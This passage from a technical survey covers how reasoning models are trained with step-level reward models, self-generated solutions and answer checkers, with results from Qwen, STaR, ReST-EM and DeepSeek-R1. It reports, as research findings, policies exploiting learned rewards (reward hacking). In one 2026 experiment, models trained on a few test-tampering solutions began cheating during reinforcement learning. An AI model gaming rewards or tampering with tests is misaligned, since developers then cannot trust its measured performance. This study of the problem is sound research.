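Sun and colleagues correct for difficulty by dividing the success rate after a step by the success rate from the bare question. A step passes if the ratio is above 0.5. A step with a 20% success rate fails if the completer solves the problem 60% of the time from the bare question, since the ratio is 0.33, while a step with a 5% success rate passes if the completer solves the problem 5% of the time, since the ratio is 1. Small success rates are hard to estimate, which weakens the method. If the completer solves a problem less than about 14% of the time, 72 continuations will usually produce fewer successes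 than the target of ten.

Ma and colleagues also vary the number of samples, drawing about 20 continuations for steps with success rates near one half and about seven for steps near zero or one. This works well with their soft labels but would work poorly with hard labels, since a correct step with a 5% success rate would show no success in seven tries 70% of the time. Their benchmark gains are hard to interpret because they report drawing training problems from the same 500-problem MATH set that they test on.

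Luo and colleagues dealt with the noise by dropping questions that were too hard or too easy for the model. This is sensible, but it leaves the hardest problems unlabelled, and human labels cost the most for those problems.

### Sampled, model-written and human labels compared

Alibaba's Qwen team had planned to build its PRM from sampled labels. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) describe how this went wrong and how the alternatives compared in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*.

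Their main measure was ProcessBench, a test made of solutions that human experts have labelled step by step. The problems come from GSM8K, MATH and two olympiad-level sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. For each solution, the PRM must name the first wrong step or conclude that there is none. If a is its accuracy on solutions with an error and b its accuracy on solutions without one, the score is

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

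This is low whenever either accuracy is low, so a PRM cannot score well by approving everything. (ProcessBench is the older benchmark on which Qwen's largest PRM did far better than on new olympiad solutions.)

The team trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on each of four sets of labels. Two sets covered the same 860,000 solutions. The team produced one by sampling eight continuations per step, and the other by having a general 72-billion-parameter Qwen model read each solution and judge its steps. The remaining two sets were Math-Shepherd's published data and PRM800K.

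| Labels | Samples | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Sampling (Qwen's data) | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Model judge (Qwen's data) | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human graders (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

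Human labels gave the best average results despite having the fewest training examples, while sampled labels gave the worst despite having the most. Sampled labels did worse relative to human labels as the problems got harder. On grade-school problems, the model trained on Qwen's sampled labels beat the one trained on human labels, but on Omni-MATH it scored less than half as well. PRM800K, the human-labeled dataset, contains only MATH problems, so exposure to similar questions doesn't explain its advantage on the olympiad sets.

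The accuracies behind the F1 scores are consistent with the bias described above. The PRM trained on Qwen's sampled labels recognized 91% of the flawless solutions on GSM8K but only 54% on Omni-MATH, which would make sense if its training data had marked many right steps on hard problems as wrong. The PRM trained on human labels recognized 86% on Omni-MATH. The one trained on Math-Shepherd's data had the opposite problem, accepting 95% of the flawless Omni-MATH solutions but locating only 4% of the errors. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but Math-Shepherd's completer may have been good enough at its problems to recover from many wrong steps.

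Sampling can be compared more cleanly with the model judge than with PRM800K, because only the labels differ. PRM800K has different problems and solutions, which could explain some of its lead. OpenAI also chose solutions that were hard to grade, which may have made each label more useful.

### Why best-of-8 gave the opposite ranking

The order of Qwen's three main label sources is reversed in the last column of the table. Across seven benchmarks, the PRM trained on Qwen's sampled labels came first and the one trained on human labels came last.

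Best-of-8 counts only the final answer. Zhang and colleagues read a random sample of the policy's right-answer solutions and found that many contained a wrong step, with the share growing as problems got harder. A PRM that correctly gives such a solution a low score may then select one with a wrong answer, and so score worse on best-of-8 than a PRM that missed the wrong step.

ProcessBench includes solutions with a right answer and a wrong step. The PRM trained on human labels found the error in 38.2% of them, and the one trained on Math-Shepherd's data found it in 3.8%. Several published PRMs also gave their lowest step score to the final step, where the answer appears, in more than 40% of solutions, so in practice they had become outcome reward models.

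How the test combines step scores also matters. OpenAI multiplied them, which makes sense if each score is the chance that one step is correct. If each score is the chance of eventually reaching the answer, multiplying counts the same risk many times. Ten steps that each have a 50% chance of leading to the answer would give a product of about 0.001. Zhang and colleagues found that PRMs trained on sampled labels chose better when only the last step's score counted, while the product or the minimum worked better for PRMs trained on the other two kinds of labels.

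The reversal deserves little weight because the three averages are within one percentage point of each other, and all are below the 66.2% that majority voting achieved without a PRM. The differences on ProcessBench are much larger.

### Keeping the labels that two methods agree on

The Qwen team addressed this with *consensus filtering*, which kept a solution only if the sampled labels and the model judge's labels had the first error at the same step. This kept about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. A PRM trained on these did far better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the sampled labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

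So sampling was mainly useful for identifying which of the judge's labels to discard. This took a lot of compute, because the team also had to sample continuations for the 60% of solutions it threw away. In a later run with 3 million solutions, the filter kept half.

A PRM trained on the filtered labels can outperform the judge that helped make them. Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM, trained this way, scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, while the judge scored 61.2 when applied to the benchmark directly. The PRM also scored 67.6% on best-of-8, higher than majority voting.

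Hard and soft labels performed about equally before filtering, as Wang and colleagues had found, but hard labels were clearly better afterwards. Luo and colleagues had found soft labels better on their unfiltered data, with 70.1% accuracy on individual steps compared with 63.3% for hard labels, though their test set was small. A plausible explanation is that soft labels preserve useful uncertainty while the data is noisy, but only make the training signal less precise once a second method has removed the doubtful cases.

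The ratio used by Sun and colleagues closes part of the gap without a judge. Training the same 1.5-billion-parameter base model on their 50,000 labels gave an average F1 of 35.5, compared with 26.6 for Math-Shepherd's data and 41.1 for PRM800K.

### Replacing the continuations with a reader

Much of the later work labels steps by having a model read them instead of by sampling. *SPARE* (Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych, 2026) gives the model a written reference solution along with the attempt. In a single pass, the model matches each step of the attempt to the relevant parts of the reference, explains its verdict and labels the step. Labelling a MATH solution this way took about 4,600 tokens, compared with 10,600 for sampling.

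On a small set of hand-labelled solutions, sampling and SPARE each labelled about 87% of steps correctly on GSM8K and 76% on MATH, but they made different mistakes. Among steps that corresponded to a single step or sentence of the source material, sampling caught 85% of the wrong steps but accepted only 67% of the right ones, while SPARE caught 70% of the wrong steps and accepted 84% of the right ones. So with a small completer on MATH, sampling's larger problem was that it rejected right steps. Rizvi and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, which would resemble Qwen's filter.

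SPARE's reward models remain weak at finding errors. The better one, with 3 billion weights, scored 27.1 on the MATH part of ProcessBench and 23.9 on Omni-MATH, where Qwen's larger model trained on PRM800K scored 62.6 and 44.3. The paper emphasizes that SPARE used only 16% as much data and that its PRMs recognize flawless solutions well. But the 3-billion-weight PRM found only 11% to 16% of the errors, which means much of its success with flawless solutions comes from approving nearly everything. SPARE also needs a full written solution for every problem, which takes more work to produce than a final answer.

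*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) collects ProcessBench results from across the field. The best PRM in its table, from Duan and colleagues' active-learning project, scores 76.0 and was trained on labels written by a language model. The PRM released with Math-Shepherd scores 31.5. OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model from 2024 with no special training as a grader, scores 87.9. A strong enough general model can therefore label steps better than any of these specialized PRMs, but it has to generate a long chain of reasoning for each solution it reads.

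The survey warns that a reward model and a policy with similar training may make the same mistakes, so the reward model accepts the policy's plausible errors and training reinforces them. Consensus filtering is at risk of this because Qwen models generated the solutions, the continuations and the judgments. The survey does not measure how often this happens. Sampling has one protection that a judge alone lacks, because each continuation is checked against an answer from outside the model. For the same reason, sampling in this form cannot label problems whose answers nobody knows.

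Zheng and colleagues also caution that a PRM can do well on a fixed test and still guide a model badly. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) tested this with Qwen's filtered 7-billion-parameter PRM on 23 sets of problems, using its scores on unfinished solutions to decide which ones the policy should extend. The best of these searches averaged about 72% accuracy, no better than the 72.7% from writing eight full solutions and picking one, and generated many more tokens.

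The scores were less reliable at earlier steps, where they matter most to the search. Their correlation with the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution, but 0.37 ten steps earlier. The correlation was also lower on unfamiliar problems than on GSM8K and MATH, which Cinquin and colleagues say the PRM was trained on.

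## Training on self-generated solutions that pass a check: STaR and its successors

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), short for "Self-Taught Reasoner", describes a simpler forerunner of DeepMind's expert iteration, which came later that year. In both methods, a model learns to imitate those of its own solutions that pass a filter, but STaR uses only an answer key as the filter. It needs about ten worked examples and a large set of questions with known answers.

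### The loop

Each round of STaR has four steps:

1. Show the model the worked examples and have it write reasoning and an answer for every question.
2. Keep the solutions whose answer matches the key.
3. Fine-tune the original model on them, which means training it to predict them token by token.
4. Return to step 1 with the new model.

Restarting from the original weights in each round is meant to limit overfitting. The loop stops when accuracy no longer rises.

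In this loop, the model learns nothing from questions it gets wrong. For those, STaR adds a step called *rationalization*, in which the prompt includes the correct answer as a hint and the model writes reasoning that leads to it. If the reasoning ends in that answer, STaR adds the solution to the training data with the hint removed from the prompt.

Zelikman and colleagues tested STaR on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights. CommonsenseQA is a set of five-option questions about everyday knowledge.

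| | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt, no training | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Training to give the answer directly | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |
| Training questions used, without hints | 69.7% | 25.0% |
| Training questions used, with hints | 86.7% | 28.7% |

On CommonsenseQA, GPT-J trained with STaR nearly matched the 73.0% accuracy of a version of GPT-3 thirty times larger that was trained to answer directly. On GSM8K, STaR improved on a very low starting accuracy, but the model never produced a usable solution to about three quarters of the training questions. Hinted solutions covered only 0.5% of the questions, so GPT-J seldom wrote a solution ending in the correct answer even when the prompt included it.

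Hints mattered more for adding long numbers. A single round with hints raised accuracy on two-digit sums from under 1% to 32%. Without them, the model had to become good at sums of one length before it made progress on the next.

### Filtering as a policy gradient

Imitating accepted solutions looks like ordinary supervised training, but it follows the same gradient as reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For one problem, let p(s) be the probability that the model writes solution s, and let r(s) be the reward. The solve rate is then the average reward:

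solve rate = Σ p(s) r(s)

Training raises it by moving the weights along its gradient. Because ∇p(s) = p(s) ∇log p(s),

∇(solve rate) = Σ p(s) r(s) ∇log p(s)

Because each term in this sum is weighted by p(s), the trainer can estimate the sum by sampling solutions from the model and averaging r(s) ∇log p(s) over them. Wrong solutions have a reward of 0, so only correct ones contribute to the average. Each correct solution contributes ∇log p(s), the direction that makes it more probable, which is also the direction in which imitation training moves the weights.

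STaR only approximates this gradient. It uses the model's most likely solution instead of a random sample, and it makes many updates on the same batch. Each round also restarts training from the original weights, so from the second round on, the solutions come from a different model than the one being trained.

If 4 of the 16 rollouts in a group are correct, filtering weights the correct ones 1 and the wrong ones 0, while GRPO weights them +1.73 and −0.58. Unlike GRPO, filtering also learns from groups whose rollouts are all correct, so it continues to use training compute on problems the model has already mastered.

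### A hundred samples per question

In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) replaced STaR's repeated rounds with heavier sampling, a method called *rejection-sampling fine-tuning*. They fine-tuned LLaMA models on GSM8K's human-written solutions, then sampled 100 solutions to each of the 7,473 training questions. They dropped any solution with a wrong answer or a faulty calculation, and kept one for each distinct list of equations. They then fine-tuned the original LLaMA models once on the human and sampled solutions together.

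| Model | Accuracy, human solutions only | Accuracy with its own samples added | Right solutions per question | Distinct solutions per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 35.9% | 41.7% | 53.3 | 5.25 |
| LLaMA 13B | 43.0% | 49.1% | 62.5 | 5.26 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 50.0% | 54.8% | 71.6 | 5.29 |
| LLaMA 33B | 54.6% | 54.5% | 88.7 | 2.78 |

The 33B model generated more correct solutions than any other model but gained nothing from training on them, because most were repeats. Yuan and colleagues think it had memorized the human solutions. The count of distinct solutions per question must include the human-written one, since it averages 1.06 for this model with only one sample per question. So 100 samples gave the 33B model only 1.78 new solutions per question, or one for every 56 samples, compared with one for about every 24 samples for the 7B model.

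Doubling the number of samples per question from 50 to 100 raised the 7B model's average number of distinct solutions per question only from 3.94 to 5.25. Keeping all the duplicates lengthened training without improving the models' accuracy.

Pooling solutions from several models worked better. The 33B model reached 57.9% when trained on solutions from all models up to its own size, and leaving out its own solutions made almost no difference. The smaller models had evidently supplied methods that the larger one no longer produced. A 65B model did not improve on the smaller models' solutions.

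Sampling took little compute compared with pretraining. It took about 10 GPU-hours for the 7B model and an estimated 4,300 for the 65B model, less than half a percent of that model's pretraining total.

### Where further rounds stopped helping

*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) returned to repeated rounds of sampling and fine-tuning, this time on harder tasks. Its method, ReST-EM, sampled 32 solutions to each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH and 64 programs for each of 2,342 introductory problems in APPS, a programming dataset that includes tests for checking programs. It kept at most ten accepted solutions per problem and trained on no human solutions. Each round fine-tuned Google's original PaLM 2 model rather than the model from the previous round.

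Test accuracy rose by about six points on each dataset, and most of the gain came in the first round. The largest model reached 41.0% on MATH after two rounds and 41.9% after three. A single round with three times as many samples reached 40.3%, 1.6 points less than three rounds with the same total number of samples. On APPS, a second round lowered test accuracy.

Accuracy on the training problems kept rising. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, which would affect APPS more because it has about a third as many problems. If so, the limit was the supply of new problems with answers or tests, and sampling more solutions could not replace them.

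The "EM" stands for expectation-maximization, a statistical method that justifies restarting from the original weights. Each round fine-tunes a model to match the solutions the previous model would write if a checker removed all the wrong ones, and this fine-tuning can start from any weights. In theory, each round raises a lower bound on the log-probability of success or leaves it unchanged. This holds only for the training problems, and only if the match is exact, so it doesn't protect against overfitting.

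The model found a correct solution to only about 5,000 of the 7,500 MATH problems. On those problems, training on one model-written solution per problem worked better than training on one human-written solution. Singh and colleagues suggest that the model learns more easily from text that resembles its own.

They also tried STaR's hints in early experiments, but the hints produced many more solutions that reached the right answer through wrong reasoning. Hints had helped Zelikman and colleagues, while more random sampling gave them lucky answers and worse models. Yet both later projects sampled that way successfully. The strength of the models may explain the difference. GPT-J solved few problems, and when sound solutions are rare, lucky ones make up more of what passes the filter.

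### Yield and purity on hard problems

If the model solves a problem with probability p, it needs 1/p samples on average to produce one correct solution. With a limit of N samples per problem, the chance of getting at least one correct solution is 1 − (1 − p)^N. An unsolved problem uses all N samples and adds nothing to the training data.

The share of accepted solutions that are right also depends on p. If the checker accepts right solutions with probability t and wrong ones with probability f, this share, the purity of the data, is

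purity = tp / (tp + f(1 − p))

The table assumes that the checker accepts every right solution, so t = 1.

| Solve rate | Samples per right solution | Chance of at least one in 32 samples | Purity if 1% of wrong solutions pass | Purity if 5% pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | nearly 100% | 99% | 95% |
| 25% | 4 | nearly 100% | 97% | 87% |
| 5% | 20 | 81% | 84% | 51% |
| 1% | 100 | 28% | 50% | 17% |
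| 0.1% | 1,000 | 3% | 9% | 2% |

The hardest problems, from which the model has most to learn, therefore yield the fewest accepted solutions, and those solutions are the least likely to be right. If the checker also rejected 14% of right answers, getting each accepted right solution would take 16% more samples, and the share of accepted solutions that are right would fall from the 51% in the table to 48%.

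If the aim is to teach sound reasoning, lucky guesses are false positives too. Suppose a model answers five-option questions, reasoning soundly on 10% of them and guessing on the rest. Guesses are right 20% of the time, so the model gets 28% of the questions right, and only 36% of the accepted solutions contain sound reasoning. With yes-or-no questions, that share falls to 18%. Zelikman and colleagues describe such guesses as an open problem for STaR. Lucky guesses are rarer when the answer is a number, though DeepMind's graders still found wrong steps in some solutions with correct numerical answers.

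Filtering also skews the training data toward easy problems. With 32 samples per problem, a problem with a 90% solve rate gives about 29 accepted solutions on average, and one with a 5% solve rate gives 1.6. ReST-EM's cap of ten solutions per problem reduces this ratio from 18:1 to about 6:1.

### How often checkers are wrong

Rule-based checkers for mathematics use fixed rules to compare a model's answer with the key. They rarely accept a wrong answer but often reject a right one. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used checkers on answers from a strong open reasoning model. More than 99% of the answers that passed were right, but the checkers rejected 14% of the right answers on average. They rejected about 22% on the most difficult of the four datasets and more than 40% on general science questions. They also rejected more right answers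 from strong models than from weak ones.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, examined 226,000 answers that a popular rule-based checker had rejected. Two language models both labelled 38.5% of them correct, and a manual review of 200 of these answers found one labelling mistake. The checker usually rejected correct answers because of words mixed into the answer, formatting, or notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality.

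The checker misjudged a far smaller share of all answers than the 38% the paper's abstract suggests. The model wrote four answers to each of more than 250,000 problems, about a million in all, and the checker wrongly rejected 87,000 of them. If it accepted most of the others, those 87,000 were about a tenth of the right answers, roughly in line with Huang and colleagues' figure.

In training, these rejections make solved problems look unsolved. Early in one of Xu and colleagues' runs, the checker accepted no rollouts for 50% of the problems, but only 35% actually had no correct rollout. For the 15% whose correct rollouts were all rejected, GRPO would have provided no training signal, and filtering would have dropped the problems.

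Which answers pass depends on a checker's settings as well as on the choice of checker. *Checking the Checkers* cites an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted from 54% to 95% of the same set of rewritten, mathematically identical answers. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a comparison of five rule-based checkers before a training run. Two wrongly accepted more answers than the others and also wrongly rejected more, and a third, the one in Xu and colleagues' study, sometimes stalled.

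The obvious fix is to check rejected answers again with a second checker. Xu and colleagues trained a small language model, TinyV, to do this, which increased the resources needed for training by 6%. Average accuracy rose by 2.6 points for one policy and 2.8 for another. Nearly all of the first policy's gain came from a 10-point rise on a benchmark of hard-to-check answers that the team had built. Its average gain on the other three benchmarks was 0.2 points, although a rule-based checker graded those and may have missed some of the improvement. Huang and colleagues used a general-purpose model as the second checker and gained 2.3 points, but training took 25.7% longer.

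A second checker of this kind can only add acceptances, including wrong ones. Language-model checkers recognize more unusual formats than rules do, but they generally accept more wrong answers. Some are also vulnerable to reward hacking, which happened in one of Huang and colleagues' runs. The checker in that run had been more accurate than its untrained counterpart on a fixed test, so such a test is a poor guide to how reliable a checker will be in training.

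### Training with a checker that makes mistakes

Low purity does less harm than the table suggests if the errors are random. Suppose again that the checker accepts right solutions with probability t and wrong ones with probability f, whatever else the solutions contain. Imitation then gives every solution a weight of f and right solutions an extra weight of t − f. The first part has no effect on average, because training a model on a random sample of its own output leaves it where it was. The gradient is therefore the one an exact checker would give, multiplied by

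J = t − f

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) uses this quantity to analyze GRPO. A checker that accepts every right solution and 5% of the wrong ones has a J of 0.95, so it should slow learning only slightly, even on a problem where half of the solutions it accepts are wrong.

Repeated filtering gives a similar result. If fine-tuning reproduced the accepted solutions perfectly, the new solve rate on a problem would equal the fraction of accepted solutions that are correct. With this checker, a 5% solve rate would rise to 51% after one round and 95% after two. Real rounds gain far less, but random checker errors would not stop the progress.

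Repeatable checker errors would stop the solve rate from improving after the first round. Suppose the checker always accepts one particular mistake, which the model makes in 4.75% of its attempts, and rejects all other wrong solutions. The first round again brings the solve rate to 51%, but now the other 49% of solutions all contain that mistake. Because the checker always accepts both the correct solutions and those with the mistake, further rounds leave the solve rate at 51%.

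Experiments broadly agree with this account. *Rate or Fate?* tested how random checker errors affect training on Python problems. The model solved 20.8% of the problems after training with an exact checker. With J at 0.3, it solved 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, so accuracy depends on more than J.

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on short programming problems while randomly reversing test results. When they reversed the results for a whole group of rollouts at once, performance fell by less than one percentage point with up to 20% of groups affected, by about two points at 30%, and substantially at 40%.

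Most real checkers would give worse results than these. Reversing the verdicts for a whole group flips the sign of every advantage in it, so a group that is misjudged in one pass is likely to move the model in the right direction in the next. If every rollout in a group is wrong, reversal marks them all as right, and the group produces no update either way. When 10% of individual rollouts were reversed instead, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.864. One likely reason is that a single false positive in an otherwise all-wrong group gets a very large advantage.

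Plesner and colleagues also drew new errors each time a problem came up, which they say does not represent a checker with lasting blind spots. When they replaced the tests with a language model that predicted the results, the outcome depended heavily on the model. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter checker and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, each in a single run.

*Checking the Checkers* collects studies that show how much worse lasting errors can be. In one, researchers replaced correct entries in an answer key with wrong answers that the model tended to give. The drop in performance grew steadily with the share of bad entries, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%. In another, researchers planted a flaw in the checker that made it reward any response containing a certain word. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under the intact checker. When the flaw worked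 only half the time, the policy did not exploit it.

Even a small share of cheating solutions in the training data can lead a model to cheat during later reinforcement learning. In a 2026 experiment that the synthesis describes, six models first learned to imitate another model's solutions, 1.2% of which tampered with the test program. Within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, two of the six had begun to cheat, and their true performance collapsed. Removing the cheating solutions beforehand prevented this, but it required a check that the cheating could not fool.

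Trainers who know a checker's error rates can adjust the training updates to compensate. One method estimates the false-negative rate by sending a tenth of all rejections to a second model. With real checkers, this method gained 1.2 to 2.8 points. It failed when the wrong answers in the answer key matched the model's own mistakes, and in that case only rechecking the key worked.

### Checking the steps with a logic engine

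None of these fixes detects bad reasoning that leads to a right answer. In *ORACLE*, Yang, Wan and Wang (2026) try to detect it with a symbolic reasoning engine, a program that derives conclusions from stated facts and rules. They apply it to questions in ordinary language, whose solutions can seldom be run as code.

The model first learns to write each step in a fixed format with a question, the relevant facts, a rule and a conclusion. It then builds solutions one step at a time, proposing nine candidates for each step. A language model translates each candidate into the engine's notation. If the engine can run it, the step scores 3 points and takes its conclusion from the engine. Otherwise, a language model judges the step and awards 2 points or none. Any candidate earns another 5 points if a language model considers it a feasible way forward. The three best candidates continue, and the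 solutions that reach the right answer become training data. A second phase of training teaches the model to prefer steps the engine could run over those it could not.

Across three models and six datasets, this method scored 3.3 points higher on average than rejection-sampling fine-tuning. When Yang and colleagues removed the engine and kept the rest of the method, accuracy fell by 0.6 points on average, with results ranging from a 1.9-point drop to a 0.4-point gain. The step format, the search and the language model's own judgments therefore probably account for most of the improvement.

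One reason is that the engine often could not run the steps. The share it could run ranged from 20% on questions that need everyday knowledge to 84% on artificial logic puzzles. On the puzzles, most of the failures the team examined were translation errors. On the everyday questions, failures usually occurred because the facts or rules were badly formed or too complicated to translate.

The engine also checks only that a step's conclusion follows from its facts and rule, both of which the language model supplied, so a step that applies a valid rule to a false fact passes. The scoring gives little extra credit for this check, with 8 points for a feasible step that the engine could run and 7 for one that only the language model approved. When steps are hard to translate, the search therefore relies mainly on a language model's judgment, which the engine was supposed to make unnecessary.

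The paper does not report how much compute it used, but the procedure implies a large amount. Each candidate step needs three calls, to write it, translate it and judge its feasibility, and sometimes a fourth to judge its correctness. With nine candidates at each stage, a five-step solution takes between 135 and 180 calls, most of them short. For rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the same team sampled six complete solutions per question.

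## Answer checks or step rewards during training: DeepSeek-R1, PRIME and PURE

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1-Zero, a language model that had learned to reason with rewards from answer keys and test suites. DeepSeek trained it without step labels or a reward model. Papers introducing two other methods, PRIME and PURE, argued that year that step rewards could make such training faster. PRIME keeps retraining its reward model, and PURE does not add the step scores together.

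### Two rules and 5.3 million attempts

DeepSeek started from its own general model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, and skipped the usual first stage of training the model to imitate worked solutions. It gave each rollout two equally weighted rewards. The accuracy reward depended on whether the final answer matched the key or the code passed its test cases, and the format reward depended on whether the reasoning appeared between designated tags.

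*DeepSeek-R1* gives two reasons for leaving out learned reward models: policies exploit them during large-scale training, and retraining them takes a lot of computing and complicates the process. The team had tried a PRM early in the project, but found it hard in general reasoning to define where one step ends and the next begins, and to tell whether a step is right. Labels from models were not reliable enough, and human labelling could not scale. The PRM was good at reranking finished solutions, but its benefits in training were small compared with the extra computation. The paper describes this attempt in one paragraph with no measurements, so outsiders can't judge how good the PRM was or how soon the policy exploited it.

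R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, each with 16 rollouts on each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million scored rollouts. The run used 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours. At the paper's assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, this cost $202,000, or about 4 cents per rollout, excluding the base model and the preparation of the problems. At the same hourly price, one sampled label for a reasoning step also cost about 4 cents in Sun and colleagues' project, though on older chips. Labelling ten reasoning steps in every R1-Zero rollout at that rate would have cost about $2.1 million, ten times as much as the run.

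DeepSeek generated 8,192 rollouts at a time and split them into 16 updates, so the run needed only 650 rounds of generation, averaging about 18 minutes each. Answer checking needs no memory on the chips, but it can be slow, especially when it means running code, so DeepSeek scored finished rollouts while the chips worked on other things. Evaluating software engineering tasks still took so long that DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on them. R1, the more polished successor to R1-Zero, fixed 49.2% of the real software issues in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, compared with 42.0% for DeepSeek-V3, which was built on the same base without R1's training.

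The results in mathematics were much better. On the 2024 AIME, an American high-school competition, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with one attempt per problem. A majority vote over 16 attempts reached 86.7%. Accuracy jumped late in the run, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum rollout length to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200.

The strength of the base model helps explain why such a sparse reward was enough. If a policy solves each problem 15.6% of the time, about 7% of its groups of 16 rollouts contain no correct answer. Early trials with 7- and 16-billion-parameter models brought no meaningful gain on AIME, and the models tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. A 7-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics improved to 22.3%.

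### The human work that remained

Rules replaced the graders, but people had already written most of the problems and their answers. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* lists these tasks for reinforcement learning on reasoning:

- 26,000 mathematics problems from exams and competitions
- 17,000 programming competition problems and 8,000 real bugs to fix
- 22,000 multiple-choice science questions
- 15,000 logic problems, some of which programs generated

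DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to tell whether they are correct. The list may not match R1-Zero's training set exactly. According to the paper, the run made 1.6 passes through its questions, which would imply a set of about 208,000 questions rather than 88,000.

DeepSeek also had to build some tests from scratch. For 7,655 problems from the programming sites Codeforces and AtCoder, whose own tests are not public, it had an earlier model write programs that generate test inputs. DeepSeek then ran existing submissions to the same problems, using correct ones to find and delete invalid tests and incorrect ones to identify which of the remaining tests could catch mistakes. The checker's quality therefore depended on having solutions already known to be right or wrong.

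R1 took more human work than R1-Zero, whose reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. Annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's solutions in a more natural style, a language model imitated the rewrites to produce more, and people checked the results. After a first round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on about 600,000 reasoning examples selected for correctness and 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation.

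A second round of reinforcement learning added learned rewards for helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek trained the helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses, using preferences from DeepSeek-V3 rather than from people. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times in randomized order, and DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear difference. The safety reward model was trained on responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response marked safe or unsafe under written guidelines.

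DeepSeek used these learned rewards only in the last 400 of the round's 1,700 steps because it had found that using them for more steps could lead to reward hacking. In its published example, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the policy got worse at Codeforces problems. Those 400 steps still seem to have helped. Over the whole round, R1's score on ArenaHard, a set of open-ended requests graded by a language model, rose from 75.6 to 92.3, while its AIME accuracy rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%.

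This is direct evidence that a policy can exploit a learned reward within a few hundred steps. But that reward came from a model of general preferences, which are a vaguer target than the correctness of a step in algebra.

### Why a learned reward wears out

The general problem is *over-optimization*. A reward model only approximates what its developers want, and a policy trained far enough to raise its score will produce responses that the model rates too highly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, to predict its choices.

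The researchers then optimized policies against the smaller models. The scores from those models kept rising, but the true score rose at first and then fell.

They expressed the true score as a function of d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from where they began. The fitted curves are

best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

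reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes the initial gain, and β describes how quickly errors in the reward model reduce it. For reinforcement learning, setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at log d = α/β − 1. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the true score peaks at 1.8 when d = 4.5 and returns to zero at d = 12.2. If a better reward model lowers β to 0.3, the peak rises to 3.1 and moves to d = 10.3.

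Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models had a lower β and that more training data generally helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Larger policies gained less from optimization but did not over-optimize faster.

Random noise alone can't explain the fall. If a reward model's score is the true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with equal variance, then choosing higher-scoring responses still improves true quality on average, but only by half as much as the score suggests. A fall therefore requires another kind of error, such as the reward model systematically overrating a type of response that the policy learns to produce.

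GRPO and similar methods often include a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. In these experiments, the penalty made training settle earlier but did not change the true score at any given distance from that policy, although the authors warn that this result may depend on the training settings. DeepSeek's limit of 400 steps is a more direct way to stop early.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later fitted the overoptimization formula for reinforcement learning to methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The formula fit well, with GPT-4's judgments used as ground truth. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats the peak of the overoptimization curve as depending on the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, so developers with less data should let the model move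 less far from its starting point.

All of this applies to a reward model that stays fixed while the policy changes. Retraining the reward model on the policy's latest output should correct its errors as training exposes them, if someone can supply new labels fast enough.

### Step rewards without step labels: PRIME

For a process reward model, the obstacle is getting new labels. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that labelling by sampling takes about ten times as many rollouts for each step as an outcome reward needs, because every step label requires its own set of continuations.

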